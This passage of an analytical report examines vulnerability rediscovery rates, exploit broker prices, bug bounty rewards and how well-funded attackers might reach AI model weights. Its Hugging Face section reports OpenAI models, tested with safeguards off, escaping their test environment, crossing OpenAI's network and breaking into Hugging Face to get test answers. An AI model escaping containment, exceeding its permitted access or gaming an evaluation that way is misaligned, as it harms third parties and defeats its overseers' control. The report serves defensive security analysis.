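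People often quote a higher figure from the paper's first version, 15 to 20 per cent a year according to Schneier on Security's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017). That version's Chrome data included repeat reports from the same person and duplicates generated by Google's automated testing system. Herr and colleagues checked the Chrome and Firefox records by hand and lowered both rates by about three percentage points.

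The two studies differ mainly in which flaws they started from. Ablon and Bogart started with flaws that an offensive group was keeping secret, and measured how many of them outsiders also found. Herr and colleagues counted how many already-reported flaws were also reported by a second person. Flaws in the second sample are probably easier to find. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people hunting for flaws to exploit look for different things, and use different methods, than people hunting for flaws to publish. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed input until it crashes, often finds different flaws than a person studying the code does.

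On the other hand, Herr and colleagues would probably have found more rediscoveries if they had been able to observe every flaw for a full year. They could observe a second report only until the fix became public, since after that nobody has much reason to send one. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

The RAND rate is the closer match for attacker coverage because it starts from an attacker's stock. But it counts discoveries by anyone, including the software maker's own staff, so bounty hunters alone must account for less than 5.7 per cent. Herr and colleagues mention evidence from one other real stockpile, the NSA hacking tools leaked by a group called the Shadow Brokers. One of the five serious flaws in the leak had already been discovered and fixed. That is 20 per cent, but five flaws are too few to support an estimate,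 and nobody knows what share of the agency's stock they made up.

### What AI models have changed

Both studies date from before AI models could search large programs for flaws. That changed quickly. Firefox 148 fixed the 22 flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found. Two versions later, Firefox 150 fixed the 271 found by an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, according to Mozilla's statement in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity.

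According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla said it had seen no bugs among the 271 that an elite human researcher could not have found. Intelligence agencies employ researchers of that standard, so they could already have held some of these flaws, but nobody outside the agencies can say how many. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, called the defects finite and said defenders could "finally find them all". If he is right, any stockpile of existing Firefox flaws will eventually run out, though new code will bring new flaws.

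Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos to run similar searches of other important software. The partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws have so far been rated critical or high. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large, because the data come from a survey of a limited number of partners.

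Cases in which several people found the same flaw are the more direct evidence of whether defenders are finding what attackers hold. A large number of finds doesn't show this by itself. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* reported that rediscovery was rising as models improved, but did not give a rate. Because of this rise, the company will give software makers 30 days instead of 90 before it discloses a serious flaw, starting in January 2027.

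Linux developers had seen the same pattern by May. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, blamed a flood of duplicate reports on people running the same AI tools against the same code, according to Tom's Hardware. Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF, an open-source security organisation, told The Register that about 30 per cent of reported Linux security bugs were duplicates (*AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*). Linux developers now generally treat a flaw found with AI as already public, according to Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026). One Linux flaw became public ahead of schedule because more than one party had found it independently, iTnews reported in *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*.

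The 30 per cent is a share of reports, while the earlier rates are shares of flaws, so they are not directly comparable. If 30 of 100 reports are duplicates, there are 70 distinct flaws. The rediscovery rate is 43 per cent if the duplicates concern 30 different flaws, but about 1 per cent if they all concern the same one.

Experiments also suggest that AI discoveries are easy to repeat. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether models weaker than the leading ones could rediscover real flaws that AI systems had found. Together, the models found most of the flaws, but no single run did. Repeating scans found more flaws, and dividing the same number of scans among different models found even more, because each model missed different ones. The test supplied the files that contained the flaws, which made the task easier than searching a whole program.

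All this evidence concerns how often two AI-assisted finders discover the same flaw. An attacker who found a flaw by hand in 2022 may hold one that current models tend to miss. AI scanning could therefore uncover flaws in old secret stockpiles much less often than two AI users find the same flaw.

Some of the figures in circulation don't measure rediscovery. Anthropic (2026) marks one of its open-source findings as a duplicate when it matches another of its own. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck took the rise in these duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600 by November, as a sign that others were finding the flaws first. A better sign is the count by Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, of 18 flaws that already had a fix when Anthropic reported them.

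### Discovery, exploitation and the half-day

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compared the growth in vulnerability discovery with exploitation by attackers. The number of newly published vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Markovic's summary in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Google's analysts saw attackers exploit only 0.23 per cent of the vulnerabilities disclosed that year.

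The flaws that AI found were more serious than the rest. Half of those that Google identified as likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 per cent of the others. The analysts think this is largely because research programs send AI agents to examine infrastructure and the boundaries between levels of access. A well-funded attacker would also look for flaws in those places.

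The new finds may have more to do with attackers than the 0.23 per cent implies, because that figure cannot show how many secret exploits stopped working. A flaw counts as unexploited if a defender fixes it before anyone attacks with it, or if an agency used it quietly against a few targets and then lost it. The same limit applies to VulnCheck's count for Anthropic. VulnCheck suggests that the company's discoveries also have little to do with attackers, since it knows of attacks using only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that it credits to Anthropic.

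Some people who deal in exploits already expect them to expire sooner. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, published by the security firm Margin Research, d'Antoine (2026) argues that a flaw in heavily scanned software is no longer a full zero-day. The exploit still works because the manufacturer doesn't know about the flaw, but buyers have to assume it will have a shorter life. She calls such a flaw a half-day because it is already "halfway to n".

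D'Antoine reasons that many of the best offensive researchers now work for AI companies, where they train models in skills they used to keep to themselves. The companies train those models on the most popular software, which is also what brokers pay most for. A customer who buys a half-day also runs a higher risk that a rival has the same flaw. D'Antoine gives no measured lifetimes for recent exploits, so the half-day is a forecast from inside the offensive industry. It is consistent with Anthropic's decision to shorten its disclosure deadline, but both are based on observations by people in the field, not on published rates.

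### Why secret flaws can still last

Attackers have AI models too. In May 2026, Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, a second check after the password, in a popular open-source administration tool. The criminals planned to use it widely, but mistakes in their code probably hindered them. Google told the tool's maker, which released a fix. A state can use the same methods with better staff, and it can replace lost exploits quickly. Even in BUSBY's pre-AI records, the median time from finding an exploitable flaw to a fully working exploit was only 22 days.

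Attackers can also keep using a flaw after it is discovered, until somebody fixes it. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described checking, disclosing and patching flaws, rather than finding them, as the new limit on progress. By late November, the company had identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and confirmed fixes for 629, or about one in eight, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). VulnCheck gives a much lower ratio, 217 fixes for 37,966 findings, but its total includes findings that Anthropic had not yet reported to anyone who could fix them.

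Large software companies seem to be coping better. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI vulnerability research, found no noticeable change in how long vendors take to fix flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which gives them 120 days to do so. Three vendors were releasing fixes for their own code at many times their earlier rate. An attacker's stock of browser flaws is therefore probably shrinking faster than its stock of flaws in small open-source components.

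Disclosure can also help attackers for a time. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in Privileged Remote Access and Remote Support, two BeyondTrust products for connecting to computers remotely. Markovic reports that one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups were within a week. For a customer that took a month to install the fix, the discovery raised the risk of attack until the fix was installed and lowered it afterward.

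Torvalds warned in The Register that AI can find flaws in closed-source programs by reverse engineering, which means working out a program's logic from the copy that customers receive. Outsiders can't do this with software that never leaves an AI developer's own servers. Bounty hunters can probe such systems only from outside, so the rediscovery rates for Chrome and Linux are a poor guide to how often they would find a flaw there that an attacker already knows.

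The developer can also scan its own code. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Attackers may have already held some of these flaws, and the fixes would have stopped them from using those flaws without the company paying a bounty. Public data would not show this. Google's analysts note that cloud companies often fix flaws found by AI in their own services without requesting a public identifier. As companies do more of this work internally, a bounty program could find a smaller share of the flaws that matter even while the system becomes safer.

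### Three exploit chains over one year

Attackers usually need exploit chains and often keep spares, so the rediscovery rate for one flaw does not say how long they keep their access. Suppose an attacker holds three separate chains of four flaws each, and a fix for any one flaw breaks its chain. Let *r* be the probability that somebody finds a given flaw, reports it and gets it fixed on the attacker's target within the year. If these events are independent:

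- probability that one chain survives the year = (1 − *r*)⁴
- probability that at least one of the three survives = 1 − [1 − (1 − *r*)⁴]³

At 5.7 per cent a year, one chain survives with probability 0.943⁴, or about 79 per cent. The probability that all three chains break is 0.21³, or about 1 per cent.

| Annual chance that a flaw is found and fixed | One chain survives | At least one of three survives |
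|---|---|---|
| 5.7 per cent (Ablon and Bogart) | 79 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 12.7 per cent (Herr and colleagues) | 58 per cent | 93 per cent |
| 25 per cent (assumed) | 32 per cent | 68 per cent |
| 50 per cent (assumed) | 6 per cent | 18 per cent |

Rediscovery at either of the 2017 rates would hardly affect an attacker with two spare chains. Ablon and Bogart similarly suggested that a few vulnerabilities in reserve may be enough. At a rate of 50 per cent, the same attacker would probably have no working chain by the end of the year. Nobody has measured a rate that high for flaws found in-house, but the 1.4-year life of BUSBY's bought exploits implies a rate close to it.

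Slow fixes can cancel most of the effect of faster discovery. If outsiders found half of the attacker's flaws in a year but only one in eight of those was fixed, *r* would be about 6 per cent, and the attacker would again have a 99 per cent chance of keeping at least one chain. If nine in ten were fixed, *r* would be 45 per cent, and that chance would fall to 25 per cent.

The independence assumption could be wrong in ways that hurt or help the attacker. If all three chains rely on the same flaw in, say, the Windows kernel, one fix breaks all of them. At 5.7 per cent, that shared flaw would lower the attacker's chance of keeping a chain from 99 per cent to 94. But a scan of one product may find several flaws from the same chain at once. This hurts the attacker less than the same number of finds spread across different chains, because fixing more flaws in a broken chain does no further damage.

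The calculation also leaves out new flaws that the attacker finds or buys during the year. An attacker who wants to steal the weights needs a working chain only long enough to copy them, so a thief whose chain breaks in June may already have copied them in March. High rediscovery rates are more of an obstacle to an agency that wants access for years than to such a thief.

### What shorter lives do to prices

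Rediscovery complicates the use of broker prices as evidence about security. Ignoring competition and the value of exclusivity, the most that a customer should pay for an exploit is roughly

maximum price = value of access per month × expected months of use

Suppose access to a phone is worth $100,000 a month to an agency. An exploit that should last 40 months is worth up to $4 million, and one that should last 10 months is worth up to $1 million. If the expected life of exploits fell from 40 months to 10, the price could fall by three quarters without the phone becoming any easier to break into. An agency that wanted 40 months of access would then need four exploits, one after another, and would still pay up to $4 million in total.

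A lower price could also mean that AI has made exploits cheaper to produce, in which case breaking in really is easier. The cost per month of working access would distinguish this from shorter exploit lifetimes, because it falls only if exploits are cheaper to produce. Price lists don't include the expected lifetimes needed to calculate it. Contract terms might offer a clue, since buyers who expect exploits to expire sooner have a reason to hold back more of the payment. Prices could also rise if scanning removes flaws faster than sellers can find new ones. d'Antoine expects the market for half-days to swing quickly between too much supply and too little.

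Bounties are harder to interpret when duplicate reports are common, because the second person to report a flaw usually gets nothing. If there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody else has already reported a flaw, a $30,000 bounty is worth $27,000 on average to the finder. If the chance is 50 per cent, it is worth $15,000. A company could therefore double its rewards as duplicates became more common and leave hunters little better off. If it also scans its own code, its payouts may fall because it finds flaws first, even though outsiders are searching just as hard.

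## What do well-funded attackers use to break in?

An attacker who logs in with a stolen password needs no exploit, so finding more flaws through bug bounties does not stop that attack. Published breach data suggest that roughly a third of intrusions begin with a software flaw, often one that already has a fix. In known cases, espionage groups rely on software flaws more than other attackers do.

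### Zero-days that attackers used in 2025

Google's analysts counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43 of the 90, or 48 per cent, affected enterprise technology, the highest share so far. About half of those 43 were in security and networking products. Operating systems accounted for 39 of the 90, including 15 in phone operating systems, and browsers accounted for less than 10 per cent.

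Fewer than half of the 90 have been traced to a particular attacker, according to SecurityWeek. Among those that have, spyware companies and their customers accounted for more than state espionage groups did, for the first time since Google began tracking. Chinese espionage groups used at least ten, twice as many as in 2024, and criminals used nine.

Spyware companies mostly want flaws in phones and browsers, for which brokers list their highest prices. By contrast, just over half of the zero-day attacks that Google attributed to state espionage groups involved security appliances and edge devices, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, which sit between a company's network and the internet. Most edge devices can't run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers, so an intruder can stay there unnoticed. A state that wants a company's model weights has more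 in common with these groups than with a police force that wants to read one person's messages. The price of an iPhone exploit chain is therefore a poor guide to what such a state would buy first.

Attackers also save zero-days for the steps that need them. In late 2025, Google obtained an exploit chain for a SonicWall remote-access appliance. Two of its three flaws already had fixes, one since March 2024, and only the last was a zero-day. A customer with the 2024 fix installed would have been safe from the chain as Google found it, even though nobody had yet reported the zero-day to SonicWall.

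Attackers may use some intrusions to find flaws they can exploit in later ones. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign in which Chinese spies stole intellectual property from technology companies, potentially including source code. This could help the spies find new flaws in those companies' products. An AI developer that uses the products could therefore be at risk from a theft at its supplier.

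### How intrusions begin

Google counts flaws, and attackers may use one flaw in a single break-in or in hundreds. Two annual reports count break-ins instead. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers the cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) pools data from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensics firms, for the year to October 2025. The table shows how often attackers used each method as the first step of a break-in, as a percentage of the cases in which investigators could identify that step.

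| First step | Mandiant, 2025 edition | Mandiant, 2026 edition | Verizon, 2025 edition | Verizon, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 33 | 32 | 20 | 31 |
| Stolen credentials, such as passwords | 16 | 9 | 22 | 13 |
| Phishing (Mandiant: by email only) | 14 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| Deceiving someone in conversation, often by phone | Not separate | 11 | Not separate | 6 |
| Insiders | 5 | 6 | Excluded | Excluded |

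Exploits are the most common first step in both new editions. In Verizon's data, they overtook stolen credentials for the first time. Verizon also began to count deception in conversation as a separate first step, which exaggerates the fall in credentials. Without that change, the figure for credentials would have been 16 per cent. Attackers also use credentials after they get in. They abused them at some point in 39 per cent of breaches, more often than they used an exploit as the first step.

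The exploit figures include n-days, because Mandiant counts any flaw listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, whether or not a fix existed when the attacker used it. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be under attack, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median time to a full fix was 43 days. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) attributes the rise in exploitation to this slow patching rather than to AI-assisted bug finding, because the data predate the surge in the latter. A bug bounty doesn't protect a company from a flaw if the company hasn't installed the published fix.

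How attackers break in also depends on where a company keeps its data. Exploits were the first step in only 6 per cent of the cloud service break-ins that Mandiant investigated, according to SecurityWeek. Voice phishing, in which an attacker telephones staff and talks them into giving access, accounted for 23 per cent, compromised third parties for 17 per cent, stolen credentials for 16 per cent and insiders for 14 per cent. An AI developer that stores its weights with a cloud provider may face a similar mix of attacks.

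Spies also break in through third parties. Mandiant describes a Chinese group that broke into an online software provider and used that access to reach a US government body and a law firm. In such a case, the final victim's bounty program might not cover the system where the attack started.

### Which break-ins get counted

Mandiant sees only organisations that noticed a problem, or heard of one from somebody else, and then hired Mandiant. Extortionists are more likely to show up in its cases because they announce themselves, while spies have good reason to stay hidden. In 14 per cent of cases, the victim first learned of the break-in from the attacker. Espionage cases had gone undetected for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days for all cases, and neither figure includes break-ins that nobody has found. Of the groups Mandiant observed, 16 per cent were engaged in espionage and 41 per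 cent were after money, according to the executive edition of its report from Google.

Verizon's sample leans even further toward crime. Ransomware featured in 48 per cent of its breaches, and espionage was a motive in only about 12 per cent of attacks by outsiders, according to the security company SpyCloud. For the 2026 edition, Verizon also collected more data in bulk from large public campaigns. Such campaigns often use one flaw against many victims, so the change in the sample may explain part of the rise from 20 to 31 per cent.

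The ranking can change depending on who investigates and when. Cisco Talos, another incident-response team, found that phishing was the first step in over a third of its cases in early 2026.

The closest figure for well-funded attackers comes from Verizon's 2025 report. According to the security company DomainTools, the report found that attackers used exploits as a first step in about 70 per cent of breaches with an espionage motive, compared with 20 per cent of all breaches. Espionage groups seem to exploit flaws far more often than criminals do, but the figure covers only espionage breaches that were detected.

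The true share of intrusions that use exploits could be higher or lower than the observed share, because some intrusions go undetected. Suppose spies carry out 100 intrusions, 40 with exploits and 60 with stolen passwords or insiders. If investigators discover half of the exploit cases (20) and a quarter of the others (15), exploits appear to account for 57 per cent of cases instead of 40. It is plausible that exploits are easier to detect, because someone who logs in with a real employee's password looks much like the employee. But an exploit against an unmonitored edge device is also hard to notice, and Charrier and colleagues think their count of 14 zero-days in such devices is too low for that reason.

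Human spies are the hardest to count. Most of the insiders in Mandiant's 2025 cases were North Koreans who had taken technical jobs under false identities to earn money for their government, and several stayed for more than a year. A state that instead placed one person at an AI developer to copy the weights might leave no trace that an incident-response firm would recognise as a break-in.

### The cheapest route that works

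Attackers can choose between these routes. Pesoli and colleagues list known flaws, credentials, exposed edge systems, deception, insiders and suppliers as possible substitutes that can cost less than developing a new exploit. Ellis concludes that "rational buyers price chains against the cheapest substitute".

If an attacker can repeat an attempt until it works, the cost of breaking in is roughly

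cost of breaking in = the lowest value, across all routes, of (cost per attempt ÷ chance of success)

The following figures are invented for illustration.

| Route | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Expected cost of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit chain | $3 million | 90 per cent | $3.3 million |
| Bribing an employee | $800,000 | 40 per cent | $2 million |
| Phishing campaign | $50,000 | 10 per cent | $500,000 |

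In this example, breaking in by phishing costs $500,000, while the exploit chain costs $3 million. If a bounty program removed enough flaws to raise the chain's price to $10 million, breaking in would still cost $500,000. If the company instead gave its staff login devices that cut the chance of successful phishing to 1 per cent, phishing would cost $5 million, and the attacker would turn to bribery at $2 million, four times the original cost of breaking in.

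An exploit's price is therefore an upper limit on the cost of breaking in. An attacker who can buy a working exploit chain for $3 million has no reason to pay more for another route, but there may be a cheaper route that isn't on any price list. So a high broker price doesn't show that a system is safe or that well-funded attackers depend on the flaws brokers sell.

States still buy expensive exploits, partly because failed attempts can alert the target. If each failure does $1 million of damage, the expected cost of phishing, which fails nine times for every success, rises to $9.5 million. Bribery rises to $3.5 million and the exploit chain to about $3.4 million, which makes the chain the cheapest option. Ellis concedes that brokers' multi-million-dollar offers for phone exploits are evidence that some customers still pay for the exploit itself rather than for any method that gets the same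 result. Such a customer may be targeting a careful person who doesn't answer strangers' messages.

Distillation is one way to get a substitute for a model's weights without breaking in. Someone trains a new model on large numbers of another model's answers, which copies part of that model's ability. According to OpenAI's *Security* news page, the company disrupted a coordinated distillation campaign in September 2026. Distillation may be enough for a competitor who wants a similar product, but a state that wants the original model would still need the weights.

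### What i-Soon charged for access

The clearest public prices for access, as opposed to exploits, are those charged by the Chinese contractor i-Soon. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* of eight of its staff and two police officers confirms the range that Ellis cites, $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox hacked. China's security services paid these prices, and paid more to have the contents analysed.

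I-Soon's leaked files show a $55,000 fee for the Vietnamese ministry, which Hotham and Teng (2024) and Dark Reading both reported. Access to the website of Vietnam's traffic police cost $15,000. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *I-Soon GitHub Leak*, noted that other ministries were worth less.

Crowdfense's price range for an iPhone exploit chain starts at $5 million, which would pay for about 67 inboxes at i-Soon's highest price or 500 at its lowest. Dakota Cary, an analyst quoted by Dark Reading, also contrasted the ministry fee with prices in the vulnerability market, and took it as a sign of how many contractors were offering such work.

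The company advertised a "zero-day vulnerability arsenal", but the indictment mostly describes spear phishing (deceptive messages written for a particular person). Much of what its customers bought therefore didn't rely on the kind of software flaws that bounty programs pay people to report.

These prices understate what a well-defended target would cost. A fee for each hacked inbox leaves out failed attempts, and i-Soon failed against some of its best-defended targets. It sent messages to more than a hundred accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency without getting in. A former employee's attempt on about 63 accounts at the Department of Commerce and its trade agency also failed, partly because the trade agency required a second check after the password. An AI developer's weights should be harder to reach than an inbox, so $75,000 doesn't estimate the cost of stealing them. But it shows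 that a state can buy secrets stolen from an organisation for much less than a broker charges for a phone exploit.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an AI system that carried out thousands of actions over a weekend. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack software, with some of their safeguards turned off, and the models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

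The incident did not involve a state, but it includes two intrusions at AI companies, because the models first had to escape OpenAI's test environment and move through its research network.

| Stage | General route | Could a bounty have surfaced it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving OpenAI's test environment | Zero-day in another company's product | Yes, if the supplier or OpenAI paid for such reports |
| Crossing OpenAI's research network | Gaining wider permissions and moving between machines | Probably not, since outsiders have no access |
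| Entering Hugging Face | Flaws in its own data-processing code | Yes |
| Spreading inside Hugging Face | Stolen credentials | Mostly not |

The first stage used a flaw in Artifactory, a JFrog product that stores software packages. Fortune (2026) reported that JFrog has since fixed the flaw. Outside researchers can study a commercial product like this without entering OpenAI's network, though they may not know that OpenAI uses it. The flaws at Hugging Face were in code that handled datasets from outside, so a bounty hunter with permission could have tested that code much as the models did.

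OpenAI concluded that advanced models can find new ways into real systems without seeing the source code. This makes bounty programs for an AI developer's internal software more promising, because bounty hunters can use such models too. The hunters would still need permission and a starting point from which they could reach the software.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion within days and reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The incident shows that attackers can get into AI companies through software flaws, but not how often a state would use one. A patient state agency might have preferred a method less likely to be detected, or might already have had a password.

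### How much of this a bounty could buy

A bounty buys flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about, so the exploit figures above, which include n-days, are upper limits on the share of break-ins it could have prevented. Neither Mandiant nor Verizon publishes the split between zero-days and n-days, but Mandiant's account of two heavily exploited business products gives a rough idea. At least four groups probably attacked SAP NetWeaver before a fix existed, and six more did so afterward. For Microsoft SharePoint, at least two groups attacked before a fix and three after. Across both products, six of the fifteen groups, or 40 per cent, used a zero-day.

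| Cases | Began with a software flaw | Began with an unknown flaw, if 40 per cent did |
|---|---|---|
| All Mandiant cases (2026 edition) | 32 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Mandiant's cloud cases (2026 edition) | 6 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Verizon's espionage breaches (2025 edition) | About 70 per cent | 28 per cent |

The 40 per cent figure counts groups, not break-ins, and two products are a small sample. Well-funded attackers probably use zero-days more often than that, which would put the share of espionage breaches involving a zero-day between 28 and 70 per cent. Many of these flaws were in firewalls, gateways and business software, so the supplier would have had to offer the bounty, or someone else's bounty would have had to cover the supplier's products. Even if such programs had bought every flaw in time, about 30 per cent of the espionage breaches in Verizon's data would still have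 happened, as would any others in which the attacker could switch to a different route.

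## Who pays for flaws on the route to model weights, and how much?

Brokers mostly advertise prices for phones and browsers, but model weights sit on servers, in a data centre that the AI developer owns or rents from a cloud company. RAND lists 38 ways to go about stealing them, in nine categories that range from exploiting software flaws to armed break-ins. An attacker who relies on software flaws will usually need them in several kinds of product, which fall into six classes:

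- Staff devices are employees' laptops and phones and the programs on them, including AI coding agents.
- Remote-access equipment, such as gateways and remote-login software, lets staff connect from outside.
- Identity systems check who somebody is and what that person may open.
- Virtual machines and containers divide a server into compartments, so that programs or customers sharing it can't reach each other.
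- Model-serving software loads the weights and runs the model when a request arrives.
- The developer's own code ties these together and controls access to the weights.

### Offensive prices for server flaws

The most detailed public prices for server exploits date from 2019. That January, Zerodium offered up to $250,000 for an exploit against the Apache or Microsoft IIS web servers, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026). It offered the same for OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Both prices were half its offer for Chrome.

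Later in 2019, Zerodium raised its prices for exploits against hypervisors, the programs that create virtual machines and keep them apart. Someone who breaks out of one virtual machine into the hypervisor may be able to reach every other machine on the same server. SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Offers $500,000 for VMware ESXi, Microsoft Hyper-V Exploits* reported that the top price for escaping VMware's ESXi rose from $200,000 to $500,000 for a couple of months, and that the offer also covered Microsoft's Hyper-V. Chaouki Bekrar, Zerodium's chief executive, said customers had earlier shown "low to no interest" in Hyper-V but demand had recently grown.

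Before that increase, Microsoft was paying up to $250,000 for Hyper-V flaws, more than any exploit buyer offered, according to ZDNet. VMware paid researchers nothing, Bekrar told ZDNet, so where a researcher would sell a flaw depended heavily on which company had made the product. China's Tianfu Cup paid $200,000 for an escape from VMware's ESXi in 2019.

Zerodium's product page listed web servers, email servers and hypervisors, but no identity systems, containers or model-serving software. Zerodium invited researchers to ask about unlisted products. Crowdfense added enterprise software to its program in 2024 without giving it a separate price, so SC Media could report only the range for the whole program, $10,000 to $9 million.

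Some prices may be missing because too few customers want the exploits. Bekrar's remark about Hyper-V suggests that brokers publish a price when several customers want exploits for the same product, and few organisations hold weights worth stealing. A state that wants those weights can still buy an exploit privately.

Criminal forums provide a few more recent figures, but these are only asking prices. According to the same compilation, a seller in 2024 offered an exploit for the remote-access software on Fortinet's firewalls for about $30,000, or $60,000 for exclusive rights. That is very cheap for an exploit against the kind of equipment that state espionage groups attack most often with zero-days. The low price could mean that such flaws are easy to find, or that the exploit was fake.

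Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) records a seller asking $200,000 in May 2026 for an exploit against Exchange, Microsoft's email server. Ten days later, a contestant at Pwn2Own Berlin won the same amount for breaking into Exchange. The seller's exploit was for the 2013, 2016 and 2019 versions, so the two exploits may not have targeted the same version. Even so, market prices and bounty payouts seem to differ much less for server exploits than for phone exploits.

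### Rewards for reporting the same kinds of flaw

Microsoft still pays up to $250,000 for a flaw that lets someone escape a Hyper-V virtual machine. Its program focuses on servers that host customers' virtual machines, such as those in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft pays the full amount for a working exploit and $200,000 for a high-quality report without one, so a researcher can collect 80 per cent of the reward without doing much of the work a broker would require.

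Google pays the same maximum for KVM, the open-source hypervisor its cloud uses. *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (Google, 2024) introduced kvmCTF, a test server on which researchers book time and try to break out of a virtual machine. The program accepts only zero-days. According to Techzine, it excludes flaws in QEMU, a program that often runs alongside KVM and imitates a computer's hardware. An attacker could still use a QEMU flaw that allowed an escape.

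Both programs pay much less for a flaw that only exposes data. Google offers $50,000 for reading any part of the host's memory, a fifth of its reward for a full escape. Microsoft offers at most $25,000 for getting sensitive information from the host or another virtual machine, a tenth of its top reward. To steal weights, an attacker needs to read data rather than control the server. A slow leak might not be enough to copy a large model, but it could expose a password or key that would let the attacker copy it.

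Contests offer rewards for some products that have no large permanent one. At Pwn2Own, which the security company Trend Micro runs through its Zero Day Initiative, contestants get a few minutes to break into an up-to-date product. The rules for the May 2026 contest in Berlin offered $250,000 for a desktop version of Hyper-V, $150,000 for ESXi and $50,000 for KVM. Escapes from containers earned $60,000 to $100,000, and attacks on model-serving software earned up to $40,000.

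The table shows the nearest published prices for each class. They are all maximums, except for the forum listing.

| Class | Nearest offensive price | Nearest reward | Who pays the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff devices | $2 million to $3 million for Chrome (Crowdfense, 2024) | $250,000 for Chrome; $100,000 for a remote attack on Windows; $40,000 for a coding agent | Google; Microsoft; Pwn2Own |
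| Remote-access equipment | $30,000 to $60,000 asked for a Fortinet exploit (forum, 2024); $250,000 for OpenSSH (Zerodium, 2019) | $200,000 for Windows remote desktop | Pwn2Own |
| Identity systems | None published | $20,000 or $101,010, under general programs for online services | Microsoft; Google |
| Virtual machines and containers | $500,000 for a hypervisor (Zerodium, 2019); none published for containers | $250,000 for a hypervisor; $60,000 to $100,000 for containers | Microsoft and Google; Pwn2Own |
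| Model-serving software | None published | $40,000 | Pwn2Own |
| The developer's own code | None published | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | The developer (OpenAI's rates) |

The Windows reward comes from Microsoft's program for test versions of the operating system. The identity row is the least certain because neither company set its figure specifically for identity systems. Microsoft's $20,000 is the most it pays for flaws in its Microsoft 365 cloud services, and Google's $101,010 was its top reward for online services after the 2024 increase. Pwn2Own Berlin had no prize for firewalls or gateways.

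### What contestants broke, and for how much

Pwn2Own Berlin first included AI products in 2025. One team broke into Triton, NVIDIA's model-serving software, with a flaw that NVIDIA knew about but hadn't fixed, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025). Dustin Childs (2025) of the Zero Day Initiative reported that a second team did the same the next day. Each team received $15,000. Until NVIDIA released a fix, an attacker with the same flaw could have used it against any Triton customer, and reporting it again would not have helped.

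For 2026, the organisers of Pwn2Own Berlin split AI products into four categories: databases, coding agents, software for running models locally, and NVIDIA's tools. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) gives the results day by day. The table shows the largest award for several targets.

| Target | What it does | Largest award | Flaws in that entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMware ESXi | Runs virtual machines | $200,000 | 1 |
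| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Gives containers access to AI chips | $50,000 | 1 |
| LM Studio | Runs models on a user's own computer | $40,000 | 5 |
| LiteLLM | Passes requests to different models | $40,000 | 3 |
| OpenAI Codex | Writes and runs code | $40,000 | 1 |
| Chroma | Stores data for AI applications | $20,000 | 2 |

Childs reported that the ESXi award included a $50,000 bonus for then running code in a second virtual machine. An intruder who rented a virtual machine on the same server as an AI developer would want to do something similar. The prizes don't rise with the number of flaws a contestant had to find. The LM Studio team earned $8,000 for each of its five flaws, while the ESXi winner needed only one.

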